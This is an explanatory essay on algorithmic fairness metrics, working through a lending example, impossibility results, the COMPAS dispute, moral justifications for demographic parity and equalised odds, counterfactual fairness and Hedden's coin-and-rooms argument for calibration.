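# When should a fairness metric be optimised? Measurement and moral justification in algorithmic fairness

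## What a fairness metric computes, and what it means to optimise one

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions, and the decisions people make with them, treat different groups. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers to choose whom to interview, and courts to decide whom to hold before trial. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's predictions, outcomes or errors across groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants, and returns a number. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophical paper, lists eleven that researchers have proposed as necessary conditions of fairness, most of which can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

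A fairness metric that is easy to calculate is useful because it lets outsiders check a system whose inner workings are secret. Building every system to score well on that metric needs a separate justification, and people who work on fairness disagree about what that justification is, or whether there is one.

### Predictions, outcomes and four counts

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. Each applicant has a group G, a decision D that follows from the model's prediction (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal), and an outcome Y (1 if the person repays, or would have repaid with a loan, and 0 otherwise). Statisticians call people with Y = 1 "positives" whether or not the outcome is good. In lending the positive outcome is repayment, but in a courtroom it is usually a new offence, so a positive prediction there counts against the defendant.

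Grouping loan applicants by decision and outcome gives four counts. True positives get the loan and repay it, while false positives get the loan and default. False negatives are refused but would have repaid, and true negatives are refused and would have defaulted.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 500 would repay, so the base rate (the share of a group that actually has the predicted property) is 50%. In B, 200 would repay, so the base rate is 20%. The model distinguishes repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

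| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Loans granted (selection rate) | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% | 50% |

### Four metrics on one table

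Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails it, with approval rates of 50% and 32%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.64, below the 0.8 threshold at which the four-fifths rule of US employment law flags a disparity. The metric reflects the idea that a benefit should reach each group in proportion to its numbers. It is also practical, because it requires only a count of who got what and no information about true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) connects this advantage with the metric's popularity in legal and professional frameworks. But ignoring true outcomes is also a weakness. A lender could pass by approving the creditworthy applicants in A and the same proportion of applicants in B at random, while a lender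 that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail whenever base rates differed.

Those two complaints led Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, to propose equalised odds, which asks for the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Here the lender passes exactly, because in both groups someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan and someone who would default has a 20% chance. A lender with perfect foresight would also pass. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so half of the table above is, in practice, an estimate.

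Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the decision. Among those the model approves, the same share should turn out to repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 80% in A and 50% in B, so the lender fails, because approved applicants in A are much more likely to repay than those in B.

Many models return a score between 0 and 1 and leave the cut-off to someone else. For these there is calibration within groups. Of the people with score s, a share s should turn out positive, in every group:

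P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

Suppose the lender's model gives 0.8 to everyone it approves in A and 0.2 to everyone it refuses there, and in B gives 0.5 to the approved and about 0.06 to the refused (40 of those 680 would have repaid). Each score then matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the model is calibrated within groups. Predictive parity still fails, because approval covers people with a score of 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, and the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* uses a similar pair of groups to distinguish them.

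So one set of 820 loans passes two of the metrics and fails the other two. Hardt and colleagues call metrics like these four oblivious because they depend only on how often each combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs, not on which facts about applicants the model used or why the groups differ. They proved that situations with different causal structures, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical statistics, and that no oblivious test can tell such situations apart.

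### Why the metrics conflict

One might hope that a better model would pass everything. With unequal base rates no model can, since even a perfect one fails demographic parity. Nor can a model that approves some repayers and some defaulters satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, and the reason for that is a piece of bookkeeping. False positives and true positives together make up everyone the model approves, so the ratio of the first to the second is (1 − PPV)/PPV. But the number of false positives is also the false positive rate (FPR) times the number of negatives, and the number of true positives is one minus the false negative rate (FNR) times the number of positives. Writing p for the base rate and rearranging gives the identity in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

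FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group B. The first factor depends only on the applicants, so the lender cannot change it by adjusting its model. Because this factor is four times as large in A as in B, the false positive and false negative rates can both be equal only if the PPV factor is four times as large in B. B therefore cannot match A's PPV as well. For B to have A's PPV of 80% and false positive rate of 20%, its true positive rate would have to be 320%, which is impossible. If the lender instead kept B's true positive rate at 80% and raised its PPV to 80%, B's false positive rate would have to fall to 5%, a quarter of A's.

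This conflict became public through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to gauge a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, which sold the tool, rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and appealed to predictive parity. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show that predictive parity did roughly hold, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended. Both sides had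 calculated correctly. Chouldechova attributed the conflict to the difference in base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, with "reoffending" defined as a new arrest or charge within two years. The identity shows that some imbalance had to appear, but not necessarily this one. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, those base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, and the actual figure was 1.9. Chouldechova also tried interpreting the scores differently for the two groups to even out the errors. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, predictive parity then no longer held, because predictions were correct for 69% of Black defendants and still 59% of white defendants.

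A second impossibility result concerns scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class (people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group), and balance for the negative class (likewise for people who turn out negative). They proved that a score can meet all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

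The proof is short and can be shown with the lender example. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay, and suppose that balance holds, so that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. For group A that gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and for group B 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if the data nearly fall under one of the two exceptions. These results don't depend on how the score is produced, so they apply to a judge's hunches as much as to a computer's output.

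The lender's scores are calibrated and its decisions satisfy equalised odds. This is consistent with the theorem because the scores still fail balance, with repayers averaging 0.68 in A and 0.41 in B. Calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a particular cut-off if the model happens to separate repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups there. I built that coincidence into the example, and it is rare in real data.

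Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups share both error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which for the lender is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The gap closes only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, meaning that the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues give an example of the second case, an imaginary bank that approves 30% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones in both of its age groups. The bank satisfies both metrics but picks out good applicants no better than a lottery would.

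Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) combine these conflicts into one statement in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any two of the following: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They also note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s. Their main theorem shows that a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist, however long, and still violate another, as long as the groups' data differ in some way. This holds even when base rates are equal. But the proof constructs the extra criterion from whatever difference remains between the groups, and that difference might be one that nobody would think unfair. The theorem rules out certifying fairness by adding criteria to the list,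 but it doesn't help in choosing among them.

### From calculating to optimising

Optimising under a metric means making it part of the procedure that builds or adjusts the system. Hardt and colleagues start with a model's decisions and a loss function, which assigns a weight to each kind of mistake. They consider every rule that uses only the original decision and the applicant's group, including rules that overturn some decisions at random. Among the rules that satisfy equalised odds, they choose the one with the lowest expected loss. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, this is a linear program with four unknowns, one chance of approval for each combination of group and original decision. As Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, engineers can also intervene earlier by altering the training data or adding the constraint to the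 training itself. They often set a maximum gap between groups instead of requiring exact equality.

The lender already satisfies equalised odds, so that program would have nothing to correct. If demographic parity replaces equalised odds, the program changes who gets loans. When the loss function weights every mistake equally, the program minimises loss by bringing A's approval rate down to 32%. It withdraws 180 approvals in A, 144 of them from people who would have repaid, and B receives no extra loans. When the loss function weights refusing a good borrower one and a half times as heavily as lending to a bad one, A keeps its 500 loans and the program approves 180 more people in B, about 169 of whom will default. Both solutions have an impact ratio of 1.0, and the difference between them comes from the loss function, which someone has to choose.

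A metric need not have this much influence on a system. The lender might only publish its selection rates and error rates, in which case the metric is a report. The choice of metric still matters, because a lender that published only equalised odds could appear to have no disparities, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies with a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners need to see. If the lender investigates whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.8, the metric is an alarm. If it builds the model so that the ratio cannot fall below 0.8, the metric is a constraint. If it decides by the ratio alone, rejecting a model at 0.79 and deploying one at 0.81 without further review, the metric is a decision rule.

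These roles call for different amounts of justification. A metric used as an alarm can be useful even if it often goes off for innocent reasons, provided that someone investigates. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* leaves room for this use. It argues that, with the possible exception of calibration, violating the statistical criteria does not amount to unfairness, but that a violation might still be some evidence of it. A constraint needs more justification, because it changes who gets the loan before anyone has looked into the cause of the gap. Weerts and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the worry that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A decision rule needs the most justification, because whoever adopts it assumes that nothing outside the formula could matter enough to change the answer.

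Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and comparing settings shows why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may be what matters for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. Each suggestion is plausible, but each depends on information that the four counts leave out, such as how a mistake affects the person and whether anyone will catch it. The metrics are calculated the same way in every setting, so being able to calculate one does not by itself justify optimising it.

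## The argument that being computable does not make a metric worth optimising

A lender that records whom it approves can quickly calculate its impact ratio and then easily build a model that raises it. The argument against doing this by default is that being able to calculate a metric does not make it worth optimising.

1. A group fairness metric depends only on predictions, outcomes and group labels. If two settings have the same pattern of all three, every such metric has the same value in both.
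2. What fairness requires also depends on facts outside those data: why the groups differ, whom a decision helps or harms, and what claims people have to the help or against the harm.
3. Two settings can have the same data and differ in those outside facts.
4. Therefore two settings can share the value of every metric and differ in what is fair.
5. Therefore the fact that someone can calculate a metric, or even the value they get, does not show that they should optimise it.

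Nobody disputes which inputs the formulas use, and it is a theorem that different situations can produce identical data. A critic of the argument would have to challenge the moral claim that fairness depends on more than the data, or find a metric that uses more of the facts.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved this theorem about oblivious tests. In terms of loans, it concerns two imaginary lenders. Each has equal numbers of applicants from groups +1 and −1, and about 88% of applicants in group +1 repay, compared with 12% in group −1.

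The ancestry lender sees each applicant's financial record, which reflects only whether the person will repay, plus some noise. It also sees the profession of the applicant's great-great-grandfather, which reveals the applicant's group and has no other bearing on repayment. Its most accurate score adds the two, so everyone in group +1 gains a point and everyone in group −1 loses one. The wealth lender sees only wealth, and group +1 is richer on average. Its most accurate score is wealth, because wealth determines each applicant's chance of repaying, whatever their group.

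Two applicants to the ancestry lender, one from each group, have the same financial record of 0.5. Their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, and their chances of repaying are about 95% and 27%. Two applicants to the wealth lender, again one from each group, have wealth of 1.5 and −0.5, and they have the same scores and chances of repaying as the first pair. The ancestry lender seems to be profiling people by group, while the wealth lender does not seem to discriminate directly.

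Any metric that uses only scores, outcomes and groups has the same value for both lenders. At the ancestry lender, belonging to group a puts the odds of repayment at e^(2a), and a record of x multiplies those odds by e^(2x), so an applicant with a score of r = a + x has odds of e^(2r). Hardt and colleagues gave the wealth lender's applicants the same odds, e^(2r) for wealth r, and gave each group's wealth the same distribution as that group's scores at the ancestry lender. The two lenders therefore have the same selection rates, error rates and calibration curves.

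The correction that produces equalised odds is also the same at both lenders. It takes a point off everyone in group +1 and gives one to everyone in group −1. At the ancestry lender, the score then depends only on the financial record, which looks like removing a prejudice. At the wealth lender, applicants with wealth of 1.5 and −0.5 get the same score, although one is far more likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". An investigator could not identify the lender from the applicants' features alone, because a single dataset can contain all three features, with wealth equal to the sum of the other two, and fit both causal stories. The investigator would have to know what the features mean or assume something about causes.

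The judgement that the two lenders differ in fairness does not follow from the theorem. Someone who thinks a score is fair whenever it means the same thing for every group will accept the most accurate score at both lenders, and someone who thinks unequal approval rates are always unfair will reject it at both. Hardt and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on their own method but still recommend equalised odds, because a test of results is often the only one outsiders can run.

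### The same numbers with different stakes

The moral claim is easier to assess if we keep the numbers fixed and change the decision. Weerts and colleagues use three cases: an employer that uses résumés to choose whom to interview, a lender, and a hospital that predicts a deadly disease and offers preventive treatment with severe side effects. The two-group table from the previous section can describe all three. Raising group B's selection rate from 32% to group A's 50% means selecting 180 more people.

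Suppose first that the decision is whether to offer a job interview. Weerts and colleagues stipulate that every candidate is qualified enough to benefit from one, so raising B's selection rate to match A's would benefit 180 more people. But their employer can hold only a limited number of interviews. With 820 places, parity would give each group 410, moving 90 interviews from A to B. Some people in A would miss out, but everyone interviewed would still benefit.

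If the decision is whether to treat someone, the positives are the people who are ill. The model found 160 of the 200 ill people in B and missed 40. Even if doctors found all 40, the other 140 of the 180 extra patients would suffer the side effects without benefit. If doctors instead chose the 180 at random from the people the model had not selected, they would treat only about 11 of the 40.

A loan is more like the treatment than the interview, because it helps someone who can repay and harms someone who will default. The impact ratio improves from 0.64 to 1.0 in all three cases.

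### Where a gap between groups comes from

The cause of a gap matters as well as the effect of closing it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) divides the path to a decision about a person into four stages, called spaces. (Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity.) In the paper's hiring example, the potential space contains each person's inborn potential to become a good salesperson. The construct space contains the abilities the person has developed by the time they apply. An employer cannot see those abilities directly, so it relies on the observed space of CVs, test scores and interviews. The predictions it makes from them form the decision space.

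Gaps between groups can arise at every step. Life's bias is the effect of circumstances, such as schools and parents' money, on how far people develop their potential. Measurement bias is error in the records of what people can do, for example when managers give women lower appraisal scores than equally able men. Weerts and colleagues use "technical bias" for a gap that the model adds, as when women and men default equally often in the data but the model approves one group more often.

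Both papers borrow an example that fits the lender. Suppose group B, with its 20% repayment rate, consists of women. Perhaps clerks gave men more time before recording a payment as late, which would be measurement bias. Or perhaps women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses, which would be life's bias. The lender's spreadsheet would look the same either way, so the causes, as Weerts and colleagues write, "cannot be deduced from the observed data alone".

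Hertweck and colleagues derive a natural-looking rule from these distinctions: an organisation should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias is present. They reason that people control neither how others mismeasure them nor the circumstances they grow up in, so they are not responsible for either and should not lose a benefit because of them.

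Calling an inequality unjust presupposes a moral theory. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust unless it reflects people's own choices. Others see no injustice when parents read bedtime stories to their children, even if the stories raise test scores and are more common in some cultures than others. Two people who agree on every fact about a gap can therefore disagree about whether anyone should correct it.

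Hertweck and colleagues then show that the rule fails in both directions. In one example, everyone has the same inborn risk of a severe congenital disorder. Pollution during pregnancy raises that risk, and discrimination has left mothers in one group poor and living near chemical factories. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month for life. The rule calls for demographic parity, because the groups have equal potential and the gap is plainly unjust. But if a test predicts the disorder perfectly, treating exactly the people who need it means more therapy for the group exposed to more pollution, and nobody has reason to want a different decision. Parity would require at least one wrong diagnosis, which would harm someone without helping anyone else.

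Hertweck and colleagues also argue that parity can matter when neither injustice nor mismeasurement produced the gap. They imagine rescue drones sent out after a flood. One group lives mostly in the dense city and the other in the suburbs, only because each slightly prefers its own company. Sending drones where they save the most lives makes a city resident perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued as a suburban one. They argue that parity has some moral force here because everyone has an equal claim to rescue. They concede that this example is weaker than the medical one, and that the best policy would balance parity against the number of lives saved. Someone who cares only about that number would give parity no weight. The medical case is more convincing, and it is enough to show that an unjust cause does not always justify the metric.

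The four spaces leave out the effect of the decision on the person, so Weerts and colleagues add a utility space. For the interview, utility depends only on the decision. For the loan and the treatment, it also depends on the construct space, meaning whether the person really can repay or really will fall ill. With this addition, they identify assumptions that could justify each metric. The moral justifications rest on two ideas of equality. Formal equality of opportunity means judging people on the merits they have, and substantive equality of opportunity adds that they should have had a fair chance to develop those merits.

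| Metric | Source of the gap | What else must hold | Moral basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Unjust life's bias | The groups have equal potential, and the decision helps everyone who receives it or harms everyone who receives it | Substantive equality |
| Demographic parity | Measurement bias | The groups' true base rates are equal, whatever the records show | Formal equality |
| Equalised odds | Technical bias | The recorded outcomes are accurate and the base rates are equal | Formal equality |
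| Equalised odds | Unjust life's bias | The effect on people depends on whether the prediction is right, and past injustice gives one group a stronger claim to avoid mistakes | Substantive equality |

Some of these assumptions rule out others. If the records are biased, equalised odds loses its justification, because its error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Equalised odds also does not guarantee equal benefit, and a model can violate it while harming two groups equally. This happens if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and the model makes 50 mistakes in each of two equally large groups, all false positives in one and all false negatives in the other. Where the same decision is worth more to one group, as an interview is to people without jobs, Weerts and colleagues find no general link between equal benefit and either metric.

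Some conditions in the table depend on inborn potential or true base rates, which no dataset records, so anyone who relies on those conditions has to defend them with evidence from elsewhere. Even with that evidence, the conditions justify using a metric only to measure fairness. Weerts and colleagues argue separately that enforcing a metric often fails to bring about the fair distribution that motivated it.

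### Equality of what?

Weerts and colleagues connect the choice of metric with an older debate among philosophers who favour equality but disagree about what should be equal. The debate takes its name from the economist Amartya Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), in which he argued that rival ideals of equality coincide when people are alike but diverge when people differ.

His main example is a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as another man does. Suppose the two have 100 units of income to share, and that satisfaction grows with the square root of income. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total satisfaction, equalises what each man would gain from one more unit, which gives the disabled man 20 units and the other man 80. Someone who wants the two to be equally satisfied gives the disabled man 80 and the other man 20. John Rawls compares people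 by the resources they hold, so his theory gives each man 50. If both men got the same satisfaction from any given income, all three approaches would give them 50 each. Fairness metrics similarly conflict when base rates differ between groups.

Sen then supposes that the disabled man has a cheerful temperament and is as satisfied as anyone else. He has ordinary resources, and extra income would do less for him than for others. He therefore has no claim to help under any of the three standards, yet he still cannot move about. Sen concludes that even a combination of the standards may be "informationally short". He makes a similar point about a woman who does the same work as the men around her. She can demand the same pay because the work is the same, whether or not lower pay would leave her worse off than them. In each case, two people can look identical on a set of measures and have different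 claims. The argument against inferring fairness from group statistics has the same form.

Sen himself proposed comparing people's basic capabilities, such as the ability to move about, meet their nutritional needs or take part in the life of the community. He called this a partial guide, admitted that any weighting of capabilities would depend on the culture, and said that his criticism of the other standards held even if readers rejected his proposal. So the lecture supports the claim that a measure can leave out morally important facts, but it does not show that every measure must.

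### Matching metrics to principles

If different ideals of equality suit different settings, we need a way to match each ideal to a metric. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan propose that a metric is apt in a context when it tracks the "mid-level egalitarian principle" that applies there, such as formal equality of opportunity. On their account, that principle follows from a fundamental moral principle and the facts of the case. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree on a metric. A utilitarian and a believer in individual rights, for example, might conclude for different reasons that a hospital should treat equally ill patients alike. People who share a fundamental principle can also disagree about a metric, because they see the facts differently or doubt that the formula captures the principle.

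Castro and colleagues test a metric against a principle by asking whether every system that satisfies the metric also satisfies the principle, and vice versa. A single counterexample is enough to answer no to either question.

To show that equalised odds is not sufficient for formal equality of opportunity, they imagine a graduate school that requires a test held only on a minority group's religious holiday. A few members of the minority take it anyway. The test is perfectly accurate, so in both groups every qualified person who takes it passes and every unqualified person fails. Equalised odds holds exactly, but the school has violated formal equality of opportunity by shutting out most of the minority.

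A defender of equalised odds could reply that the school should count the qualified people who stayed away as false negatives. If 100 members of the minority were qualified and five sat the test, the true positive rate would then be 5%, and the metric would show the problem. This is a good reply, but the formula does not determine who belongs in the data, so whoever does the counting must already know that the date kept people away.

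To test whether equalised odds is necessary for formal equality of opportunity, they imagine an employer with an accurate but imperfect aptitude test. Minority applicants are more often qualified than majority applicants, because other employers discriminate against them and leave good candidates on the market. Suppose that in both groups 90% of those who pass are qualified and 90% of those who fail are not, and that 60 of 100 minority applicants pass, against 20 of 100 majority applicants. Then 54 of the 58 qualified minority applicants pass (93%), compared with 18 of the 26 qualified majority applicants (69%). The employer violates equalised odds while judging everyone on merit by the same test. A qualified majority applicant might still resent the higher risk of failing the test, but that complaint appeals to a different principle from formal equality of opportunity.

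Formal equality of opportunity is not always the right principle either. In another version of the graduate-school case, everyone can sit the test, but minority applicants do badly because they cannot afford to prepare. The school considers all applicants on merit, but Castro and colleagues still judge this unfair. Someone who chose a metric because it tracked formal equality would have chosen the wrong target.

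### A metric that includes causes

Counterfactual fairness, unlike the metrics so far, takes in facts beyond predictions, outcomes and group labels. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For someone in group a with features x, the requirement is:

P(D[G←a] = d | X = x, G = a) = P(D[G←b] = d | X = x, G = a), for every decision d and every group b

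The expression D[G←b] means the decision the system would reach if the person's group were b and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. Calculating it requires a causal model that specifies the background factors and how each variable depends on the others.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression plus one point if they belong to that group, and a driver in the group scores 3. The calculation has three steps:

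1. Infer the background factor from what is known. The driver's aggression must be 2.
2. Change the driver's group in the model.
3. Recompute whatever depends on it. The liking for red falls to 2.

An insurer that sets prices using only the preference for red would have charged this driver less in the other group, so its pricing is not counterfactually fair, even though it never used race. An insurer that uses both race and the preference for red can calculate the aggression score and charge the driver the same in either group. Ignoring race can therefore introduce the unfairness it was meant to prevent. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership does not cause.

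The definition can also deal with biased records. In another of their examples, a city predicts crime from arrests, and some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Equalising error rates on the arrest data would leave that bias in place, whereas a causal model can include differences in policing. This metric is therefore a counterexample to the claim that metrics use only predictions, outcomes and group labels.

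The difficulty moves to the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues take as given. Silva (2024), who helped propose counterfactual fairness, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that causal models can make the same predictions for all observations and experiments yet imply that different predictors are fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that an analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Even the verbal definition varies. A loan example in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) changes the applicant's race or gender and keeps every other attribute constant. The insurer that looks only at the liking for red would pass that test, because the liking for red would stay the same.

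Silva was replying to Rosenblatt (2022), who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. If so, the causal model is almost irrelevant, and counterfactual fairness adds little to an ordinary group metric. In Rosenblatt's tests on several datasets, two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Silva objects that demographic parity compares groups, while counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in a counterfactual world. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, one can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. If Silva is right, counterfactual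 fairness adds a great deal to a group metric, but the data alone cannot show whether a system satisfies it.

Castro and colleagues argue that even with the correct causal model, counterfactual fairness could differ from substantive equality of opportunity. In one example, a law school admits people on the strength of a pre-law course. Applicants come from two racially integrated high schools, to which they were assigned by chance, and only one school offers the course. Changing an applicant's race would not change the result, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but half the applicants never had a chance to qualify. In a second example, an employer hires interns who speak Spanish. Every student could have taken Spanish classes, but many Hispanic applicants also speak the language at home. Changing such an applicant's ethnicity might change their Spanish test score, so the policy is counterfactually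 unfair, although everyone had the opportunity to learn.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that being able to calculate a metric does not by itself justify optimising it. Castro and colleagues doubt that any metric suits every context, but they do not argue that such a metric is impossible. They claim only that none of the measures they discuss can serve as an off-the-shelf test for any of their ideals of equality. Their evidence is narrower than their summary suggests, because they work through only four of the nine pairings of three measures with three ideals.

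The argument also has a logical gap, because two settings can share every metric value and differ in fairness even if satisfying some metric is necessary for fairness in both. Having a valid driving licence does not make someone a good driver, but it may still be right to require one of everybody. Calibration is the main candidate for such a condition, and neither the two lenders nor the graduate-school case rules it out. The most accurate score is calibrated at both lenders once they convert it into a probability, so a defender of calibration can say that both meet this requirement and that whatever is wrong with the ancestry lender has another cause.

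A universal criterion could also use more information than predictions, outcomes and group labels. For example, "Give each group the same expected benefit, after allowing for what its members are responsible for" might be correct everywhere, and nothing in the argument counts against it. But nobody could calculate it from those three inputs alone, so it would not support the inference that a metric is worth optimising because it is computable.

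The argument applies equally to a model with no fairness constraints, so it gives no reason to prefer one. A lender that drops every fairness constraint and maximises accuracy is still optimising a number and relying on facts outside the data. If clerks recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's, the most accurate prediction of those records would reproduce the clerks' bias. The lender would have to justify that choice of target, just as it would have to justify demographic parity.

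## The case for one statistical criterion in every setting

Several philosophers think that one metric is necessary for fairness in every setting, although they disagree about which one. A metric is necessary for fairness if every fair system satisfies it, and sufficient if every system that satisfies it is fair. Whether a metric is worth optimising is a separate question, which depends on whether building a system to satisfy it leads to better results than the alternatives would.

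### Coins and rooms

The best-known argument for calibration works by elimination. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and checks which of eleven proposed criteria it violates. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, such as scoring someone lower because she is a woman.

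His predictor forecasts whose coin will land heads. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room they are in, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

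Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads, and in room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the second. The base rate is therefore 50% in both rooms, but ten of the eleven criteria fail:

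| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
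| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Only calibration within groups holds, because in each room the share of people who get heads matches their score.

The error rates differ only because the coins in room A are easier to predict than those in room B. A coin with a 0.125 chance of heads is easy to predict, while a prediction about a coin with a 0.6 chance is little better than a guess. The impossibility results concern groups with unequal base rates, but the two rooms have equal base rates.

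Equalising the error rates would make the predictions worse. The rooms are the same size and have the same base rate, so equal error rates would mean equal numbers of mistakes. The algorithm makes four mistakes in room A and eight in room B, and it can't make fewer than eight in room B using the labels. It would therefore have to double its mistakes in room A, without benefiting anyone in room B.

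One might object that a prediction about a coin can't treat anyone unfairly. Hedden replies that we could attach rewards and penalties to the predictions, and the algorithm would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. He also replaces the coins with loans. People have different chances of defaulting, perhaps because of past injustice, and an algorithm predicts each person's true chance. If these people are then split between two rooms at random, the same ten criteria can fail. How people came to have those chances may be unjust, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because they are in room B.

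Hedden concludes that none of the criteria is necessary for a fair predictor, except perhaps calibration within groups. Calibration survives his test, but that does not prove it is necessary. He supports calibration by arguing that if the same score meant a 60% risk for men and a 40% risk for women, relying on it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their sex. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient, since fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership and close substitutes for it. A gap in false positive rates might still be evidence that an algorithm relies on race, for example, but how strong that evidence is depends on the base rates and on how many hard cases each group contains.

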